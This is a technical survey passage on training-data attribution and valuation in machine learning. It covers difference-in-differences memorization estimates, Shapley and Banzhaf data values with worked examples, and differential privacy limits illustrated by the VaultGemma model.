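The simplest estimate subtracts the model's average performance on held-out texts from its average performance on a batch of training texts. This is valid if both are random samples from the same source. If the batch happened to be easier, the estimate will be too high. The *difference-in-differences* method, a standard tool in economics, corrects for this by comparing how much each group improved:

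$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big).$$

Here $g$ is the step at which the model trains on the batch, $c$ is a later checkpoint, and $\infty$ marks the held-out texts. $\bar Y$ is the average log-probability that the model gives the texts in a group. Suppose the batch's average rises from −100 just before step $g$ to −90 at checkpoint $c$, while the held-out average rises from −104 to −99. The batch's average is 9 higher at checkpoint $c$, but it was already 4 higher before step $g$. The estimated effect is the batch's increase of 10 minus the held-out increase of 5, which is 5.

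The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without training on the batch, the model would have improved on it as much as it did on the held-out texts. This assumption can hold even if one group is harder from the start, but it can fail if the groups differ in how much they gain from the rest of the data. For instance, if many held-out texts had copies in the training data between the two checkpoints, training on those copies would improve the model on the held-out texts, and the estimate would be too low.

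Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of eight open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured performance on 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. All the models memorized batches to some degree just after training on them, but many of these effects were no longer detectable by the end of the first pass through the data. Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest model showed no lasting memorization. Texts from the end of the pass were memorized best. The researchers suggest this is because the lower learning rate near the end makes updates smaller, so they overwrite less of what the model has just learned.

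These results describe the actual Pythia models rather than an average over hypothetical training runs, but they are averages over groups of texts, so they don't show whether a model memorized a particular document. The method also measures only how training on texts affects the model's predictions of those same texts. It can't measure how a document changed the model's answer to some other question, because the model giving the answer has trained on that document along with everything else, which leaves no comparison group.

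### Correlations with the training data

A cheaper approach compares a model's performance on different questions with the amount of similar text in its training data. In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) converted texts to vectors and measured the density of training texts around each question $x_q$ as

$$\mathrm{density}(x_q)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x_i,x_q),$$

where $K$ is large for similar texts and small for dissimilar ones.

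In their first experiment, they intervened on the fine-tuning data of Llama 2 7B by adding paraphrases or exact copies of 1,000 of the 14,042 questions in the MMLU test, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Accuracy on the leaked questions rose, as did the density around them. Because they chose those questions at random, we can attribute the rise in accuracy to the leak.

The researchers then studied Pythia's pretraining data without changing it. The result depended on how they measured density. When they used only the 1,000 nearest texts, passages in denser regions had lower *perplexity*, meaning the model predicted them better. When they used a random sample of the data, the trend was weakly reversed. For MMLU questions, density measured from the nearest texts had no reliable relationship with the question's perplexity and only a slight one with the correct answer's.

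Even a strong correlation would not have shown that the nearby texts caused the good predictions. Conventional writing tends to have many close neighbors and is also easy to predict, so a model trained without those neighbors might do just as well. Text length is another confounder because it directly affects perplexity. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had to restrict their charts to texts of similar length, but there is no similar way to control for everything that makes a text conventional.

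### Whole training stages as treatments

Developers usually train a model in stages, such as pretraining and fine-tuning, and a fault may come from any of them. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect as the final model's performance minus the performance of a model that skipped the updates in that stage. They estimate this effect for one specific model by adding up the effects of the separate updates. The calculation is similar to unrolled differentiation and also accounts for momentum and weight decay.

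The sum is only a first-order approximation. Suppose a model starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each training number in turn, with 2 and 4 in the first stage and 6 and 12 in the second. It ends at 8.125.

| Stage skipped | Final value | Exact effect of the stage | Sum of single-update estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 7.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 6 and 12 | 2.5 | 5.625 | 4.75 |

The two stages' exact effects add up to 6.25, but together the stages moved the model by 8.125. Stages interfere with each other just as documents do, so their effects aren't shares of a total. Skipping pretraining is also an odd counterfactual, because the resulting model would be fine-tuned from random parameters.

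### Learners that change their own data

So far, changing one example has left the rest of the data as it was. In systems that learn from their own actions, such as a language model trained by reinforcement learning on responses it has written, the change can also alter the data collected later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) separates two counterfactuals for such a learner. *Replay* changes the learner's response to one event and keeps the later data it actually collected. *Intervention* makes the same change and lets the learner collect its later data again.

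The effect of a training example when later data is held fixed can have the opposite sign from its effect when later data can change in response. Suppose a learner starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each number it sees. It first sees a 2 and moves to 1. It then collects a 12 if its value is at least 1, and a 14 if its value is lower. With the 2, it collects the 12 and ends at 6.5. Without the 2, it would end at 6 if it still saw the 12, but at 7 if it collected the 14 instead. The 2 therefore raises the final value by 0.5 when later data is held fixed and lowers it by 0.5 when later data can change.

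| Version of events | Second number | Final value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 12 | 6.5 | |
| Ignore the 2, replay the later data | 12 | 6 | −0.5 |
| Ignore the 2, collect again | 14 | 7 | +0.5 |

Rege shows that the effect of a small intervention equals the expected replay effect plus a correction for the change in which data the learner is likely to collect:

$$\mathcal I^{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[\mathcal I^{\text{rep}}\big]+\sum_{c}\dot Q(c)\,F(c).$$

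Here $c$ is a possible continuation of the data, $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which its probability changes, and $F(c)$ is the performance of the learner it leads to. The results of replay on every possible continuation generally don't determine the correction, because replay doesn't measure how the environment responds to a changed learner.

The correction can be calculated if the learner affects its data only through its own choices and if the probabilities of those choices are known. An example is a recommender that chooses which article to show but has no effect on who visits the site. The gap is small when learning is slow, and for one simple learner it shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

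Rege proves that opposite signs can occur for a learner that chooses between two options with uncertain rewards. The informal explanation is that an unrewarded poor choice pushes the learner toward the better option, so ignoring the event would do harm that replay does not capture. But under the update rule given for that learner, a reward of zero leaves it unchanged, so the explanation illustrates the idea but does not describe the case in the proof. The results are theoretical, and the size of the gap has not been measured for language models.

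### Overdetermination

An outcome is *overdetermined* when several causes were each enough to produce it. Because of this, checking whether the model would have given the same output without a document is an unreliable test of whether that document contributed. If the training data contains three copies of a fact and each is enough to teach it, removing any one copy leaves the output unchanged, even though the model learned the fact only from these copies. When a model needs two documents to work out an answer, removing either one prevents the answer, so both pass the test.

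| Effect of one document | Three copies, any one enough | Two documents, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| With all the others present | 0 | 1 |
| With none of the others present | 1 | 0 |
| Average over random halves | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Real training data contain many near-copies. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that, among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorization (a correlation of −0.39). Measures based on what a model can reproduce instead increase with duplication, since models reproduce repeated text more readily.

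Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested this conflict in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on question-and-answer records. A thousand records were unique, and another hundred each appeared as an original and four copies with one token of the answer replaced. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the records, and measured the influence of every record on every other.

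| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a record on its own loss | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Overlap between generated and true answer (0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

Training on a record reduced the loss on it only a third as much when it had near-duplicates, yet the models reproduced the answers in such records far more closely. Ranking records by their effect on their own loss to judge which ones the model is most likely to reveal would therefore get the order backwards.

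The near-duplicates were only partial substitutes for one another. If any one version had been enough to teach the answer, a given version would have mattered only in the 1 in 16 models where the other four were missing, and its effect would have been about 0.09 rather than 0.495. Each additional copy evidently lowered the loss further, and a version may also have been the only source of its own replaced token.

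In such cases the full pattern of influence is more informative than any single score. Meeus and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 for images whose largest influence barely exceeded the second largest. In the clearest case, a training image had an effect of 0.6680 on itself, and a near-duplicate in the training set had an effect of 0.6681 on it.

Formal theories of responsibility address overdetermination, but Zhang, Du and colleagues note that these theories mostly deal with small cases, such as two people throwing rocks at a bottle. For training data, a practical alternative is to make the "but for" claim about a set of documents. Ilyas and colleagues do this with images by searching for a small set whose removal changes a prediction, and retraining can test the claim. The claim applies only to the whole set. Removing a single image may change nothing, and removing a different set might also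 have changed the prediction.

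## Valuing data for a whole model with cooperative games

*Data valuation* scores training examples for their worth to a model's overall performance, usually by averaging each example's effect over many subsets of the data. This combines two separate choices. The *target* is the behavior we measure, such as one prediction or the accuracy on a whole test set. The *rule* turns those measurements into a score, using either one removal from the full data or an average over many subsets. Either target works with either rule:

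| | One removal from the full data | Average over many subsets |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Leave-one-out effect on a query, which Koh and Liang estimate | Linear datamodels |
| Overall performance | Leave-one-out effect on test accuracy | Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf |

The survey by Deng and colleagues likewise notes that methods of measuring influence typically don't depend on the choice of target.

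If a model's performance is its total score on a set of test questions, then under both rules an example's value for the whole test is the sum of its values for the separate questions. An example worth 0.4 on one question and −0.4 on another is worth 0 across the two, although it strongly affects both answers.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way in 1953 to divide what a group of players earn together. Data valuation treats training examples as the players and the model's performance as the earnings. Let $U(S)$ be the performance of a model trained on subset $S$, on a scale where training on nothing scores 0. Imagine adding the $n$ examples one at a time in a random order, and crediting each with the rise in performance when it arrives. An example's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all possible orders:

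$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big].$$

If three documents state the same fact, the first one added to the training set raises accuracy from 0 to 1 and the other two add nothing. Each document comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or *axioms*:

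- **Null player:** an example that never changes performance gets 0.
- **Symmetry:** two examples that have the same effect on every subset get the same value.
- **Linearity:** if performance is a sum of several scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for each score.
- **Efficiency:** the values of all the examples add up to the performance of the full data set.

### What each average asks

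The *Banzhaf value*, which John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s to measure voting power, gives every subset equal weight:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal D\setminus\{i\}}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big].$$

Giving every subset equal weight is the same as using random halves of the data, so each of the three copies again gets 1/4. The rules also differ when a model needs two documents together to answer a question:

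| Rule | Each of three copies | Sum | Each of two needed documents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Banzhaf value measures how much the example would add, on average, to a random half of the other data. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) note in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that it equals the example's coefficient in a datamodel fitted without a penalty to random halves of the data.

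The Shapley value also averages over the amount of other data. We can calculate it by drawing a share $a$ at random between 0 and 1 and including each other example with probability $a$. A copy's effect is then $(1-a)^2$, and averaging this over all shares gives $\int_0^1(1-a)^2\,da=1/3$.

In larger data sets, the two averages weight subsets very differently. With 1,000 other examples, over 99 percent of the Banzhaf weight falls on subsets containing between 450 and 550 of them. Only about 10 percent of the Shapley weight falls there, and about 1 percent falls on subsets with fewer than ten examples.

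A Shapley value doesn't correspond to any single retraining run. In the three-copies case, a model's accuracy on the fact is either 0 or 1, so adding or removing a copy changes it by 0 or 1, never by the copy's Shapley value of 1/3. The values also don't predict the effect of removing a group or training on it alone. Two copies have a combined value of 2/3, but removing them from the full data doesn't change accuracy, and training on them alone gives an accuracy of 1.

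### Mislabeled data and noisy rankings

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) introduced *Data Shapley*, which applies the Shapley value to training data. Calculating it exactly requires training a model on every subset of the data, so they sampled random orderings of the examples instead. They retrained the model after adding each example and stopped once performance was close to that of the full data set, treating the contributions of the remaining examples as zero.

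They tested the values on three data sets with some wrong labels, training a different model on each. Checking examples from the lowest value upward found the wrong labels with fewer inspections than checking by leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression but performed about as well as random inspection for the other two models.

The players can also be whole data sources. Ghorbani and Zou valued the patient data from 22 British health centers for predicting future cancer diagnoses. They found that Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for colon cancer, and suggest this is because age was the strongest predictor overall but didn't differ significantly between Nottingham's diagnosed and healthy patients. But the centers had only 3,180 patients in total, so Nottingham may have had too few for an ordinary age difference to reach significance.

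Random variation between training runs makes such values less reliable. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) repeated the valuation of CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seeds used in training. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley, so the rankings were almost unrelated. The paper proposed the Banzhaf value as a more stable alternative.

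The Banzhaf value is stable because it spreads its weight over many models. Suppose we train one model on each subset of a 20-example data set, and each performance score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The noise in an example's value then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points for leave-one-out, about 0.1 for Shapley and 0.002 for Banzhaf. The Shapley value is noisier than the Banzhaf value because it gives a weight of 1/20 to the single comparison that involves the full data set, and another 1/20 to the one that starts from no data. Real estimates use only a sample of the subsets, so the practical difference is much smaller.

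Wang and Jia proved a worst-case version of this advantage for *semivalues*, the rules that satisfy all the axioms except possibly efficiency, which include Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out. They defined a rule's *safety margin* as the smallest disturbance to the performance scores that could reverse the order of two clearly distinguishable examples, and showed that Banzhaf has the largest safety margin of any semivalue. They also report that Banzhaf detected wrong labels better than the other semivalues they tested when training involved randomness. But a stable ranking is not suited to every question, and the Banzhaf value is not very informative about examples that matter mainly when data are scarce or nearly complete.

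### Valuing data within one training run

Retraining-based values describe what examples contribute to many hypothetical models. Wang, Mittal and colleagues proposed *In-Run Data Shapley* to value data for one actual model. They treat each training step as a separate game whose players are the examples in that step's batch. A subset's utility is how much validation loss would fall if the step used only that subset's gradients. An example's score is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps, and all the scores add up to the total fall in loss.

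To avoid testing every subset of a batch, they approximate the loss near the current parameters. For example $i$ in batch $\mathcal B$,

$$\phi_i\approx\eta\,g_v^\top g_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_i^\top H_v\sum_{j\in\mathcal B}g_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_i$ is the example's gradient, and $g_v$ and $H_v$ are the gradient and Hessian of the validation loss. (Their formulas score the change in loss, so the signs here are reversed to make helpful examples positive.) The first term alone is the idealized version of TracIn, and the second corrects for overlap within the batch.

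Suppose that three identical examples each move a parameter by 1, starting from 0, and that the validation loss is $(\theta-4)^2$. Including one, two or three of them lowers the loss from 16 to 9, 4 or 1. Each example has a Shapley value of 5, a third of the total fall of 15. The first term gives 8 for each example, or 24 in total, which is more than the initial loss. Subtracting the overlap of 3 from each 8 gives exactly 5.

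This method measures a different counterfactual from retraining-based Data Shapley. Each step's game starts from the parameters the actual run had reached, so removing an example from one step never changes the steps that follow. Wang, Mittal and colleagues interpret the sum as the change in loss from training on only a subset of the data, but a real run on that subset would pass through different parameters.

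The difference matters when copies appear in separate batches. If a model learns a fact in one step and never forgets it, the first of three copies gets a score of 1 and the other two get 0. Averaging over random data orders would give each copy 1/3, because the order of training then plays the same role as the order of arrival in Shapley's definition. The formula splits value among near-copies only within a batch, although Wang, Mittal and colleagues say that near-copies in the training set share their value.

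They applied the method while training GPT-2 on the Pile, a large text collection, with copyrighted material removed. The version without the overlap term took about as long as ordinary training, and the full version took about twice as long. In a subset of about 10 billion tokens, roughly 16 percent of the texts had negative scores. Retraining without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25 percent fewer steps, which supports using the scores as a filter.

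Their conclusions about copyright have weaker support. A Wikipedia passage about a musician ranked around 142nd of some 320,000 texts for new writing on a similar topic, but 20,917th when the texts were ranked by shared words. They infer that authors may deserve compensation even when an output doesn't resemble their work. The ranking shows that training on the passage pushed the model in a direction that helped with such writing, but they didn't retrain without the passage to see whether the model would have learned the same thing from other texts.

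*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) emphasizes another limitation, that the scores depend on a validation set chosen before training. The fast calculation also assumes plain gradient descent, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that it doesn't extend directly to Adam, of which AdamW is a variant. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used gradient descent as a stand-in. This is risky because in later tests on GPT-2, the gradient descent formula predicted single-step effects much worse than the AdamW formula did.

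### Why the highest-valued examples can make a poor training set

In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) show why choosing the examples with the highest values can fail when the budget is limited. In their example, three clients hold data, and the test questions come equally from sources A, B and C. In one case, each client has data from a different source. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both have data from A and B, while client 3 has data from C.

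| Clients used for training | Performance, separate sources | Performance, clients 1 and 2 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so we can't use the values to distinguish the cases. If we can choose only two clients, every pair is equally good when the sources are separate, but we need client 3 when they overlap.

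A data set of $n$ examples has $2^n-1$ nonempty subsets, and $n$ values generally can't determine how well a model trained on each subset performs. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how performance depends on the data, no test based only on Shapley values is guaranteed to compare two subsets better than random guessing. A similar result holds for Banzhaf values and leave-one-out scores.

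Real data sets often have structure that makes Shapley values useful for selecting training examples. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers performance, and we select exactly as many examples as there are clean ones, the clean examples will be those with the highest Shapley values. Shapley selection is also optimal at every subset size if each example has a fixed weight and performance always rises with the sum of the selected weights. In experiments with logistic regression, selecting by Shapley value did about as well as random selection on clean data, and sometimes worse. When many labels were wrong, it matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. Success at finding mislabeled data is therefore weak evidence that Shapley values are useful for choosing among good examples.

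Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to redundancy, in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*. They define the *curvature* $c$ as the largest share of its initial effect that any example loses once all the others are present. If adding examples never hurts performance and has diminishing returns, selecting the top-ranked examples by any semivalue achieves at least $(1-c)^2$ of the best performance possible with the same number of examples. In the three-copies case, a copy's effect falls from 1 to 0, so $c=1$ and the guaranteed fraction is zero.

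On eight problems small enough to find the best selection order exactly, the best existing method was 8 to 24 percent below the optimum, and on one of them that method was random selection. Chi and colleagues propose choosing training examples that cover as many validation examples as possible, where a training example covers the validation examples that are similar to it and have the same label. With 500 examples chosen, average accuracy was 0.828, barely above Data Shapley's 0.820. For fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter language model, a version of the method scored 63.9 percent on average, compared with 62.8 percent for random selection.

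Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, argue that the values are useful but that adding them up across the test set discards too much. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value $\phi_i(v)$ for each validation example $v$, and chooses the subset $M$ that maximizes

$$\sum_v-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i(v)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly additional value stops counting. In the overlapping case above, clients 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 for questions from A and B, and client 3 has a value of 1 for those from C. With $\lambda=1$ and one question per source, clients 1 and 2 together score −1.74, while clients 1 and 3 score −1.58. NASH therefore chooses client 3, although the total values of the two pairs are equal.

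Tian and colleagues justify this by assuming that an example that helps with a particular prediction never hurts it, whatever other examples are in the training set, and vice versa. They report few violations in practice. NASH outperformed random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size in their main experiments, which included fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. It makes better use of the values but doesn't entirely remove the overlap problem. After choosing client 1, it still gives client 2 some credit for A and B, although client 2 would add nothing.

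### Fairness or bookkeeping

Ghorbani and Zou present the axioms as requirements of equity. Wang, Mittal and colleagues go further and argue that the Shapley value removes the ambiguity about which attribution framework to use, because only it satisfies all four axioms.

That uniqueness depends on efficiency, the axiom that seems most like an accounting rule. Leave-one-out and Banzhaf are semivalues, so they also satisfy the other three axioms. Ghorbani and Zou list only those three, and incorrectly state that these axioms determine the Shapley value up to a constant and that leave-one-out violates them. Wang and Jia report the objection that efficiency shouldn't be required, because model performance usually isn't money and finding bad data requires only a ranking.

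Efficiency matters for dividing a fixed sum, and rescaling another rule's scores isn't a full substitute. Suppose that one of the three copies is also the only document that answers another question. Its Shapley value for the two questions together is $1/3+1=4/3$, out of a total of 2. If we rescale its Banzhaf values to the right total on each question and then add them, we get the same 4/3. If we add them before rescaling, we get 10/7. The document's share therefore depends on when we rescale, whereas the Shapley value needs no rescaling.

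But consistency doesn't settle most questions of fairness. The axioms don't determine which tasks count toward performance or which training process produces it. For three copies of the same example, retraining-based Data Shapley assigns values of 1/3 each, while In-Run Data Shapley can assign 1, 0 and 0. Each division satisfies all four axioms for its own utility function.

Symmetry is also contestable, because it gives an original article and an unauthorized reprint the same credit if they have the same effect on the model. We could instead average only over orders in which the original comes before its reprints, which would give the original all the credit. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes an "asymmetric" Data Shapley for markets in AI models. Any such rule needs information that the performance scores don't contain, such as who published first.

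### When an owner submits duplicates

Suppose that three owners each submit one copy of the same fact, and one of them then submits more. If extra copies don't improve the model, the total to divide stays at 1, but the values change:

| Copies from the first owner | First owner, Shapley | Each other owner, Shapley | First owner, Banzhaf | Each other owner, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
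| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

Under Shapley, the duplicates shift credit from the other owners to the first owner. Symmetry requires every copy to get the same value, so an owner with more copies gets more in total. Banzhaf values shrink so quickly as copies are added that the first owner gains nothing in absolute terms. But if a buyer rescales them to divide a fixed payment, the shares are the same as under Shapley. Under Shapley, an owner who is the only source of a fact gains nothing from duplicating it, because the copies split the credit that one copy would have received.

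Treating owners rather than documents as the players removes the incentive to submit duplicates, because each owner then gets 1/3 however many copies they submit. The first owner could still register under two names and raise their combined share to 1/2, so a buyer would need to verify the owners' identities.

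## Differential privacy as a limit on any example's effect

Attribution methods estimate how much an example changed a model. *Differential privacy* limits in advance how much any example can change one. Its definition compares *neighboring* data sets, where one contains a single unit of data, such as an example, that the other lacks. A random training procedure $\mathcal A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbors $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D'$ and every set $E$ of possible trained models,

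$$\Pr[\mathcal A(\mathcal D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal A(\mathcal D')\in E]+\delta .$$

The inequality holds with the two data sets in either order, so it covers both adding and removing the unit. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both were zero, neighboring data sets would produce the same distribution of models, so training could learn nothing from the data.

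### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network privately is to change each step of gradient descent. *Clipping* shrinks any example's gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a fixed limit $C$. The algorithm then adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise $\xi$ from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\Big(\sum_{i\in\mathcal B_t} g_i\min\big(1,\,C/\|g_i\|\big)+\xi_t\Big).$$

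Suppose a model has one parameter, the clipping limit is 5, and three examples have gradients of 2, −3 and 40. Clipping reduces the last gradient to 5, so the sum is 4. Removing the last example then changes the sum by 5 instead of 40. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 10, someone who sees only the noisy sum can't tell with any confidence whether the example was included.

Each batch is also a random sample, so an observer doesn't know which steps used a given example. An accounting method combines the privacy loss from all the steps into a single $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

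### From the guarantee to a leave-one-out bound

Small leave-one-out effects don't show that training is private, because each effect describes one example, one data set and one behavior measure, while the privacy guarantee covers every example, data set and outcome. For example, removing one of three documents that state the same fact has no effect, but if the same procedure trained on a data set with only one of them, removing it would change the model's accuracy on the fact from 1 to 0.

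In the other direction, the guarantee does limit leave-one-out effects. Suppose that a behavior measure $B$ always lies between 0 and $M$, and let $\mu$ and $\mu'$ be its expected values with and without the example. We can write an expected value as an integral of probabilities and apply the guarantee to each one:

$$\mu=\int_0^M\Pr[B>t\mid\mathcal D]\,dt\le\int_0^M\big(e^\varepsilon\Pr[B>t\mid\mathcal D']+\delta\big)\,dt=e^\varepsilon\mu'+M\delta .$$

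The same argument works with the data sets swapped, so

$$|\mu-\mu'|\le(e^\varepsilon-1)\min(\mu,\mu')+M\delta .$$

Applying the first inequality to $M-B$ gives another limit, which is tighter when the measure is near its maximum. For the probability of an event, with negligible $\delta$, the two limits together give these results:

| Probability without the example | Most it can be with the example, ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
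|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 11% | 27% | 74% |
| 50% | 55% | 82% | 93% |

The guarantee is strongest for events that would be rare without the example. For events with mid-range probabilities, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 allows a single example to raise the probability from 12 to 88 percent.

The bound on expected values applies only to measures with a maximum, such as accuracy. Cross-entropy loss has no maximum, so if it is enormous in a few runs, removing one example can change the average loss greatly even when $\delta$ is tiny. The bound also applies only to averages over the random noise, so it doesn't cover MAGIC's question, which fixes every random choice. With the noise fixed, removing one example could still turn a right answer into a wrong one.

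### Copies and the unit of protection

To get a guarantee for a group of $k$ examples, we can remove them one at a time and apply the inequality at each step. The factor $e^\varepsilon$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$, and $\delta$ grows to at most $k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\delta$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and ten copies of a document, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If an event has a probability of 1 percent without the copies, the bound is far above 100 percent and therefore useless. Eight copies are enough for the guarantee to allow a rise from 1 percent to 99 percent.

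The protection a differential privacy guarantee gives depends on its unit. If the unit is a sequence of text, a document that spans ten sequences gets only the weaker guarantee for a group of ten. If the unit is a person, the algorithm has to clip the combined gradient of everything that person contributed. This protects people who contribute many documents, but someone has to work out whose data is whose. Neither unit protects a fact about a person that other people have written about repeatedly.

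### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained from the start with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025), states a guarantee of $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences per batch. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping limit, which is less than the largest contribution a single sequence could make to a step. Random sampling must therefore provide much of the protection. If the 13 trillion tokens of training data made up about 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence would have been in only about 4 of the 100,000 batches.

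Repeated sequences count as separate units. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. Long documents also take up several sequences. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly for whole documents:

| Material | Sequences | Largest factor by which it can raise a probability |
|---|---|---|
| A passage in one sequence | 1 | 7.4 |
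| A short document included seven times | 7 | 1.2 million |
| A report of about 10,000 tokens, included once | 10 | 485 million |

In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact." This is reasonable for a long password or a verbatim passage, because a model that never saw it would have almost no chance of producing it, and multiplying that chance by 7.4 would still leave it tiny. For a yes-or-no fact, the formal guarantee is too weak to support the claim, although one sequence among billions may have much less effect than the guarantee allows. Sinha and McKenna also note that the model can generally provide information that appears in many sequences, and that when the data map clearly to users, protecting users would be better than protecting sequences.

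Sinha and colleagues tested for memorization by giving the model the first 50 tokens of roughly 1 million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. They detected none, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10 percent as memorized, whereas they found some in every earlier Gemma model they tested. But they drew the samples uniformly from the different collections, so the samples probably included few of the heavily repeated passages for which the guarantee is weakest.

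In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi deliberately tested repeated text, using 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, a model of about the same size, and 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, which used a similar training recipe. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't confirm how often each passage appeared there, and a model can sometimes complete predictable text that it never saw. Predictability doesn't explain one of their examples, in which VaultGemma supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of effectively random characters. These results don't contradict the differential privacy guarantee, which allows repeated text to have a large effect.

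Privacy had a substantial cost in performance:

| Benchmark score | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Sinha and colleagues compare this performance to non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy alone doesn't explain the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) later scored the factual accuracy of text that the two models wrote. VaultGemma averaged 43.2 percent on AI topics and 39.5 percent on science topics, while Gemma 3 averaged 51.9 and 50.4 percent.

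### Why rare cases are costly to protect

The largest of these gaps is on factual questions, and many of their answers may appear only a few times in the training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason to expect such a loss. He studies classifiers, using the measure of memorization that he and Zhang later applied to images.

A training set of 50,000 bird photographs might contain only one of a particular species. Memorizing that photograph's label is worthwhile if about 1 in 50,000 future photographs will show the species, but gains almost nothing if the species is far rarer. A single photograph isn't enough to determine which is the case, so a learner has to memorize the useless examples too in order to benefit from the useful ones.

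How much this matters depends on how many rare kinds there are. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17 percent are the only ones of their kind. With ten classes, the best possible error rate is about 15 percent, and an algorithm that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

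Differential privacy prevents this memorization when the rest of the data gives no clue to the label. With ten equally likely classes, a model trained without the example is right 10 percent of the time. Training on the example can raise this to at most 27 percent if $\varepsilon=1$ and 60 percent if $\varepsilon$ is about 1.8. Small groups lose the most accuracy. Feldman estimates that, with $\varepsilon$ at about 1.8, a group with 5,000 kinds and 50,000 examples loses about 1.5 points of accuracy, while a similar group with 10,000 examples loses about 3.5.

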